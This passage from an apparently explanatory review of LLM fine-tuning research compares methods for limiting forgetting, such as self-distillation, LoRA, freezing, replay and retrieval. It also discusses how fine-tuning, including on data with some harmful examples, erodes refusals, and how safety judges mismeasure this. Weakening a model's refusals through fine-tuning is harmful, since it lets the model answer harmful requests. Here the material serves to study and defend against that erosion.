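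A better test would measure refusals after factuality tuning or abstention training. The closest result is from Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, who found that safety scores fell after training on invented terms, though the drop was significant in only two of their four models.

### Keeping updates away from refusal features

The refusal-preserving method relies on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Mahmoud and colleagues trained on the outputs of attention heads over 1 billion tokens of web text and chat. They then looked for features linked to refusal, using about 200 harmful requests that the model had refused, and features linked to hallucination, using 500 commonsense questions with wrong answers. After they dropped the features linked to both, the remaining refusal features defined a subspace S.

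At each training step, the method removes the part of the gradient that lies in S:

g⊥ = g − Π(g),

where g is the gradient and Π(g) is its projection onto S. If S were the first axis and the gradient were (3, 4), the projection would be (3, 0) and training would use (0, 4). With plain gradient descent, the update would then stay out of S. But the researchers trained with AdamW, which rescales each coordinate separately, so if they projected the gradient before that rescaling, some movement within S could return. Changes outside S might also affect refusals through later layers.

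The method brought harmful replies back to roughly the original rate in both models. The paper reports a 19-point improvement over ordinary SFT in Llama's average score on seven tasks, but its SFT average is wrong. The seven listed SFT scores average 68.7%, not the 56.2% reported, so the improvement is about 6 points. The method's average was about 1 point lower than LoRA's.

The researchers also tested the method on training data in which 10% of the examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. With LoRA alone, Llama gave harmful replies to 55% of AdvBench requests, compared with 4% when the method protected refusal features. The rate was 40% when the method protected randomly chosen features instead, which is good evidence that the choice of features matters. The result doesn't confirm that hallucination and refusal share heads, though, because the researchers didn't test a version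 that kept the features linked to both.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be hard to use at scale because it requires an SAE. A developer would have to train one for each model. The researchers also select the features before fine-tuning, so the list may become outdated if training changes how the model represents refusal.

### The same training can look safe or unsafe

Measured losses of refusals depend heavily on the model, the training data and the test. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA on five harmless datasets, using four settings for each combination. They saved the models after each of five epochs and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. For the four datasets with checkable answers, the table shows the percentage of harmful replies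 before training and at the most accurate checkpoint:

| Model | Before | School maths | Science reasoning | ARC (multiple choice) | BoolQ (true or false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Training can improve a model's performance on a task without weakening its refusals. Accuracy on the training task rose in all 16 cases, while harmful replies increased in 11 and decreased in 5. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 48% to 74% on the science questions and became slightly safer.

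The high rates for the Qwen models after training on ARC are largely due to measurement error. The models had learned to answer with a single letter, and they did so even when asked for something harmful. The automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, classed many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. It also flagged the reply "FALSE" from a model trained on BoolQ. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same judge after training on multiple-choice questions and didn't report whether the replies made sense, so some of their 9.2% could be due to the same error.

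The length of training also matters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful replies generally increased during the first two epochs and then declined. By the end of training, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before. Mahmoud and colleagues trained for only one epoch, so they may have measured a temporary loss of safety.

Even the direction of the change can depend on the test. After training on school maths, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful replies than the original model on one set of requests and more on another. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the rate of harmful replies sometimes fell during training while the rate of compliance, scored by a second judge, rose. Both can happen at once because a reply can comply with a request without being harmful.

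These differences also affect comparisons between remedies. SafeLoRA, an earlier method, adjusts the weight changes after training to keep them closer to those that made the original model safe. In the Llama experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model gave harmful replies on AdvBench slightly more often with SafeLoRA than with plain LoRA (3.5% compared with 2.9%). Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate checkpoint for each method. They found that SafeLoRA reduced harmful replies from 6.9% to 3.2% when Llama 3.1 8B trained on school maths, but increased them from 3.6% to 6.7% when it trained on science questions.

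## Which methods limit drift, and what do they cost?

To protect a model's old answers, developers can limit how far training changes its outputs or its weights, or they can choose different training data. Kaplan and colleagues tried all three on the mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts that had lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy on held-out facts by about 15 points. Among the methods that still let the model learn the new facts, self-distillation, which limits changes to outputs, worked best.

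### A penalty for departing from a snapshot

The procedure starts with one epoch on known facts alone, which teaches the question format and adds no new facts. The researchers then freeze a copy of the model, called the teacher, and continue training the model itself, the student, on known and unknown facts together. The student minimises

loss = L_task + λ · L_distill,

where L_task is the ordinary loss for reproducing the training answers. L_distill is the average, over the token positions in each batch, of

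τ² · KL( softmax(z_teacher/τ) ‖ softmax(z_student/τ) ).

Here z stands for the logits, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and τ is a temperature. A temperature below 1 gives the most probable tokens more weight. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

On a known fact, the two parts of the loss agree, because the teacher already gives the right answer. On an unknown fact they conflict, and the student has to compromise. Suppose the training answer for Bergadena is Greece and the teacher gives each country y the probability p(y). If τ is 1, the student's best distribution for this question is

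q(y) = [1(y = Greece) + λ p(y)] / (1 + λ),

where 1(y = Greece) is 1 for Greece and 0 for every other answer. If λ is 1 and the teacher gives Greece a probability of 0.02, the student should give it 0.51. With τ at 0.5, the ideal is somewhat higher, about 0.63 if the teacher was certain of a single wrong country. Greece is then the most probable answer, but the student is far from certain of it.

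Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of Greece until it is close to 1. Self-distillation stops raising it much earlier, so less of the change can spread to Milan, which may be part of why the method works. Stopping early may also be a drawback, because a model that gives Greece a probability of 0.6 will often name another country when it samples its answers. Kaplan and colleagues report how many new facts the model learned, but not the probability it gave them.

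The table shows final accuracy for each method at its best setting:

| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Distance penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Weight decay shrinks all weights towards zero. The distance penalty grows with the squared distance between the model's weights and those of a snapshot. EWC also penalizes this distance, but more heavily for the weights that mattered most for earlier data. Measuring that importance properly requires the earlier data, but the pretraining text wasn't available, so the researchers estimated it from a sample of the known facts. They tried only two sizes of LoRA, and the model forgot slightly less with the larger one.

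The result held in the two larger models, where self-distillation kept held-out accuracy at about 95%, compared with 85 to 86% for ordinary SFT.

When Kaplan and colleagues used a snapshot from before any fine-tuning as the teacher, the student learned new facts much more slowly and reached lower held-out accuracy than with any other snapshot they tried. That teacher had not learned the question format, so the penalty presumably made it harder for the student to learn it. Snapshots from after the first epoch gave steadily worse protection. A weaker penalty let the model learn new facts quickly but also forget more, while a stronger one (λ = 1.5) reduced forgetting but required many more epochs.

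The method also needs memory for a second copy of the model, and every batch requires an extra pass through that copy. Aggarwal and colleagues excluded all such methods from their study of multilingual training because they thought keeping both sets of weights on the graphics processors would take too much memory.

### Why limits on weights did worse

Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with their associative-memory model. In that model, the size of the weight change from a training step on Bergadena is

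‖ΔW‖ = η · ‖u_Greece − ū‖ · ‖k_Bergadena‖.

This expression doesn't include Milan's key, so the distance penalty for a change of a given size is the same whether or not the change affects Milan's logit. If Milan's key is (1, 0), changing the first weight by 0.1 changes Milan's logit by 0.1, while changing the second weight by 0.1 doesn't affect it. Both changes incur the same penalty.

A stronger penalty of this kind suppresses both harmful and harmless changes. With a much stronger version of EWC, held-out accuracy rose to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. In the experiment with 10,000 city-like names, the researchers also matched the gradient size of the distance penalty to that of self-distillation. The model still lost about 10 points, as it did with ordinary SFT, so gentler training in general can't explain the benefit of self-distillation.

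However, the self-distillation penalty never covers Milan directly, because it applies only to the questions in the training batch. Kaplan and colleagues argue that it protects held-out facts because their subjects have representations similar to those in the batch. Half of the training data in the main experiment consisted of known facts about the same four relations, so the batches contained many similar subjects. A developer whose data contains nothing similar to the facts at risk may get less protection.

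They also tested how much of the output distribution the penalty needs to cover. When the penalty compared teacher and student only on the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of about 152,000, forgetting fell to about 3 points, as with the full penalty. Those tokens held 91 to 92% of the teacher's probability. When the penalty covered 76 random tokens instead, the model lost about 10 points, as with ordinary SFT.

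This shows that the probable tokens are the ones to constrain, and for questions about countries, many of them will be names of other countries. But 76 random tokens from a large vocabulary will rarely include a plausible answer, so constraining them was bound to have little effect. A stricter control would leave out those names and keep the other probable tokens.

### Freezing part of the model

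Freezing is cheaper than self-distillation, but it mostly works by stopping the model from learning new facts. Besides the attention weights, Kaplan and colleagues trained parts of the 1.5B model's feed-forward layers, which contain two matrices that expand each hidden state (gate and up) and one that compresses it again (down):

| Part in training | New facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
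| Attention | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward, down only | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward, gate and up only | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Feed-forward, all | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Everything | 94.6% | 78.0% |

Models that learned more new facts lost more old ones, and the researchers conclude that the amount learned matters more than which part of the model they froze. Two models, one with only the query attention matrix trained and one with only the value matrix trained, were exceptions. They learned less than 1% of the new facts, yet their held-out accuracy was 90.1%, lower than after training the down matrix. They also answered slightly fewer of the known training questions correctly, so they may simply have learned the format less well.

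Freezing everything except attention didn't protect the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Kaplan and colleagues write, without giving figures, that they had to restrict training to a single attention matrix to get the same stability. This may be because the attention weights of a larger model have enough room to store new facts. Whatever the reason, developers can't assume that a freezing method that works in a small model will work in a larger one, and current commercial models are much larger than these.

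### Training only on what the model knows

Leaving unknown facts out of the training data gives the best protection for well-known facts, but it harms the ones a model can barely recall. The table shows approximate accuracy of the 1.5B model on held-out facts:

| Training | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, known and unknown facts | 80% | 43% | 14% |
| Self-distillation, known and unknown facts | 92% | 58% | 13% |
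| Ordinary SFT, known facts only | 95% | 60% | 4 to 5% |

Before fine-tuning, the model got about 16% of the WeaklyKnown questions right. Kaplan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training only on easy facts reinforces a way of retrieving them that doesn't work for facts the model has barely stored.

How much the loss matters depends on how common such facts are. Only 5% of the questions in the development set were WeaklyKnown, while 47% were HighlyKnown and 32% MaybeKnown. Weighted by these shares, the model's overall accuracy would be about 52% after ordinary SFT, 62% after self-distillation and 64% after training on known facts only. But the researchers chose relations with many HighlyKnown facts. With the less familiar mix of questions that Gekhman and colleagues used, self-distillation and training on known facts would both give an accuracy of 37 to 38%, and self-distillation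 would also have taught the model its new facts.

Developers also have to test the model repeatedly on every question to find out what it knows. This is manageable for short questions with one right answer, but much harder for ordinary instructions, where a single reply may contain several facts. The resulting labels describe only the model tested, so a developer would have to repeat the work for the next one.

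### A small test on ordinary instructions

To see whether their remedies work on realistic data, Kaplan and colleagues trained the 1.5B model for five epochs on the 15,000 Alpaca examples. They tested its memory with 229 questions about facts it had known. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, also compared its replies to 200 instructions with reference replies, and the table gives the share of comparisons the model won, counting ties as half:

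| Training | Replies preferred (epoch 4) | Known facts: start | Known facts: best epoch | Known facts: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 82.1% | 86.9% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 82.1% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 81.7% | 86.0% | 86.0% |

Without any training, the model's replies won 38 to 40% of comparisons, so the remedies kept most or all of the improvement in replies. They also ended with more correct facts than ordinary SFT. The differences are small, though. The self-distilled model answered 13 more questions correctly than the ordinary SFT model, and its replies were preferred on about 4 more instructions out of 200, or about 2 points. Three tests of the same untrained model also differed by 2 points, so the study can't show that self-distillation improves replies. The attention-only model had won 50.3% of comparisons at epoch 2, so it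 may not be worse at following instructions.

Ordinary SFT scored highest on facts after the third epoch, and neither remedy matched that score at any epoch. It then lost 15 questions in the next epoch. Stopping one epoch earlier would have avoided that loss without a second model or any freezing. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that unknown facts do almost no harm until the model memorises them. But the replies were best at epoch 4, and Kaplan and colleagues don't report how good they were at epoch 3, so stopping early may mean worse replies.

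It is also unclear whether the test measures forgetting alone. The researchers based the questions on facts in Alpaca examples, and the paper doesn't say clearly whether those examples stayed in the training data. If they did, the model was trained on some of the facts it was later tested on, and a test on unrelated facts might show larger losses.

### Replaying older material

Replay mixes data similar to the old training data into the new. The known facts in the main experiment already served as replay data, but they didn't preserve the held-out ones. Aggarwal and colleagues tested replay on a different problem, the loss of English ability when English-tuned models train on other languages.

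In generative replay, the model answers English instructions before the new training starts, and these answers make up a small share of the new training data. This resembles self-distillation because the old model's outputs serve as a target, but the developer can delete the old model once it has written its answers. The study compared generative replay with replaying the original English answers, with LoRA and with three ways of freezing layers. One froze ten randomly chosen layers, and another the ten layers that had changed most during the earlier English training. The third, Spectrum, froze the half of the layers whose weights looked least like random noise.

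The table shows average scores for English, then for other languages. MultiAlpaca and mOpenOrca are multilingual instruction datasets. The mOpenOrca averages omit one English and one multilingual test, so they aren't comparable with the rest.

| Method | Mistral, MultiAlpaca | Llama 3, MultiAlpaca | Mistral, mOpenOrca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before multilingual training | 0.449, 0.262 | 0.372, 0.405 | 0.529, 0.203 |
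| Ordinary training | 0.332, 0.302 | 0.178, 0.302 | 0.376, 0.173 |
| Replay, 5% own answers | 0.394, 0.298 | 0.236, 0.348 | 0.320, 0.171 |
| Replay, 10% original answers | 0.404, 0.276 | 0.345, 0.359 | 0.341, 0.168 |
| Freezing ten random layers | 0.336, 0.209 | 0.164, 0.287 | not reported |
| Freezing the most-changed layers | 0.294, 0.263 | 0.306, 0.320 | 0.364, 0.282 |
| Freezing by Spectrum | 0.363, 0.237 | 0.329, 0.261 | 0.431, 0.225 |
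| LoRA | 0.341, 0.321 | 0.142, 0.075 | 0.469, 0.183 |

No method was best in every case. Replay was best for English on MultiAlpaca but made English worse on mOpenOrca, where LoRA did best. On MultiAlpaca, LoRA severely degraded Llama's performance. Llama's multilingual score was higher before the training than after any version of it, so skipping the training would have been best. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing a model on other languages before deciding to train it further.

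They also measured drift in Mistral on MultiAlpaca, using the covariance shift. Generative replay reduced drift across all layers, and freezing the layers that changed most limited it to fewer layers. The researchers conclude that controlling drift preserves English, but their scores only partly support this. Replay raised the English score from 0.332 to 0.394, while freezing lowered it to 0.294 even though it also reduced drift.

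Replay adds 5 or 10% more data and increases computation roughly in proportion. Freezing layers reduces computation, but by less than the share of layers frozen, because the text still has to pass through them.

### Letting the model write its own answers

In ordinary SFT, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In on-policy training, which includes most reinforcement learning, it learns from answers it has just generated. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two by training Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. It tested dozens of versions, trained with different settings, on six unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and MMLU. As the model improved at the new task, its scores on these benchmarks fell substantially with SFT but hardly changed with reinforcement learning. SFT showed the same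 trade-off on the chemistry questions in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Most work on drift stops at 8 billion, so the 14-billion model provides some evidence beyond that range.

Reinforcement learning also changed the model's representations less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did. Shenfeld and colleagues fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to the models and compared their hidden states with those of the original model, using a version of centered kernel alignment (CKA) that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. The similarity score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, although the two models did about equally well on the new task.

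One proposed explanation for why reinforcement learning causes less drift than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is that a task often has many correct solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose the model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.3 and by method B with probability 0.1, and otherwise gets it wrong. If training rewards only correctness, the probabilities of A and B should grow in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is then about 0.9, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If the SFT training answers all use method B, the divergence is 2.3. If they all use a method to which the model had given a probability of 0.001, it is 6.9.

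Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this under simplifying assumptions that real networks don't fully meet. They tested it on a small image classifier that had learned about clothing and handwritten digits. They trained it further on whether digits are odd or even, and accepted any even digit as a right answer for an even one. When they chose the training labels to keep the divergence as small as possible, the classifier forgot even less about clothing with SFT than with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the answers the model trains on, and there are other ways to get such answers.

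In the same classifier, the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting. Drift in hidden activations was again a weaker predictor, accounting for 52 to 55%, and changes in the weights accounted for 34 to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

The invented cities suggest that this rule has limits. The model learned the city-like names and the random identifiers equally well, and both were paired with arbitrary countries, so the divergence on the new facts was presumably similar. Yet the city-like names caused far more forgetting. A measurement on the new task alone can't show how closely the task's subjects resemble what the model already knows.

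Reinforcement learning is also of little use for teaching facts. The question of which country Bergadena is in has only one right answer, so training has no nearby alternative to find. If the model gives Greece a probability of 0.005, learning to always answer "Greece" means a divergence of 5.3, whatever the training method. The model would also guess right only once in 200 attempts, so it would rarely earn a reward. Good scores on general benchmarks don't guarantee that a model still admits ignorance either. In experiments by Song and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics nearly eliminated abstention.

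Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a method that works without rewards, called SDFT. The same model plays both teacher and student. The teacher sees the question x together with an example answer c, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training brings its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's by minimising

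KL( π_student(· | x) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, c) ).

Swapping the two distributions gave better results in practice. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher changes during training, unlike the frozen snapshot that Kaplan and colleagues use.

SDFT depends on the teacher answering well while staying close to the original model. On a test of tool use, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when it saw an example answer, as the teacher does. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 for this teacher and 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the same examples, so SDFT gives the student a nearer target, though the student may not end up at the same distance.

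Because the teacher is given the answer, SDFT can also teach facts that the model would never produce on its own. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. For both facts and skills, they report higher accuracy on the new material and substantially less forgetting than with SFT. However, training is slower because the model has to write an answer to each question before it can learn from it. The model must also be good enough at using examples to act as its own teacher.

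### Smaller steps

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest precaution, but theories differ on how much it helps. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, a lower learning rate delayed changes in representations more than changes in output, so it should let a model learn a new behaviour with less drift. Kaplan and colleagues' forgetting formula also gives less forgetting at a lower learning rate, but only for a fixed number of updates. If each new fact needs twice as many updates of half the size, their total effect on Milan is about the same.

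Kaplan and colleagues chose their learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, by weighing how fast the model learned new facts against how many old ones it lost. They don't report results for the rates they rejected. *RL's Razor* tested SFT at rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, and even the best run forgot more than reinforcement learning did. Aggarwal and colleagues used a rate of only 1 × 10⁻⁶, and Llama still lost half of its average English score. The training data and tests differed greatly between studies, so this doesn't show that low rates are useless, but a low rate was clearly not enough by itself.

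### Adding facts without training

Retrieval avoids the problem by leaving the weights unchanged. A developer stores new facts in a searchable collection, and for each question the system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The added text changes the hidden states only for that conversation, so a passage about Bergadena can't permanently impair the model's recall of where Milan is. The developer can also correct a fact by editing a document.

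With retrieval, every question requires a search and a longer prompt, and the answer can still be wrong if the search finds the wrong passage or the model misreads the right one. Retrieval also doesn't teach the model a format or a skill, so a developer may still want some fine-tuning, preferably on data without new facts.

| Method | What it protects | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
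| Self-distillation | Most well-known and partly known facts | Little, though new facts may be less certain | A second copy of the model and an extra pass per batch |
| Weight penalties | A few of the facts at risk | New facts, if the penalty is strong | Little computation, but careful tuning |
| LoRA | Slightly more facts than weight penalties; uneven results for English | Little in the factual test | Less memory than full training |
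| Training attention only | Known facts in the 1.5B model, but not in the larger ones | Nearly all new facts | Less computation, plus tests for each model |
| Training on known facts only | Well-known and partly known facts | All new facts, and recall of weakly known ones | Repeated tests of what the model knows |
| Stopping early | Known facts, until memorisation begins | Most new facts | Regular tests during training, and perhaps poorer replies |
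| Replay | English in some experiments, but not in others | Sometimes part of the gain in other languages | 5 to 10% more training data |
| Reinforcement learning | General skills and representations | Facts the model can't guess | A reward and many sampled answers |
| SDFT | General skills | Little, according to its developers | Example answers and slower training |
| Lower learning rate | Uncertain | New facts, if training ends too soon | More training steps |
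| Retrieval | Everything in the weights | New skills and formats | A search and a longer prompt for every question |
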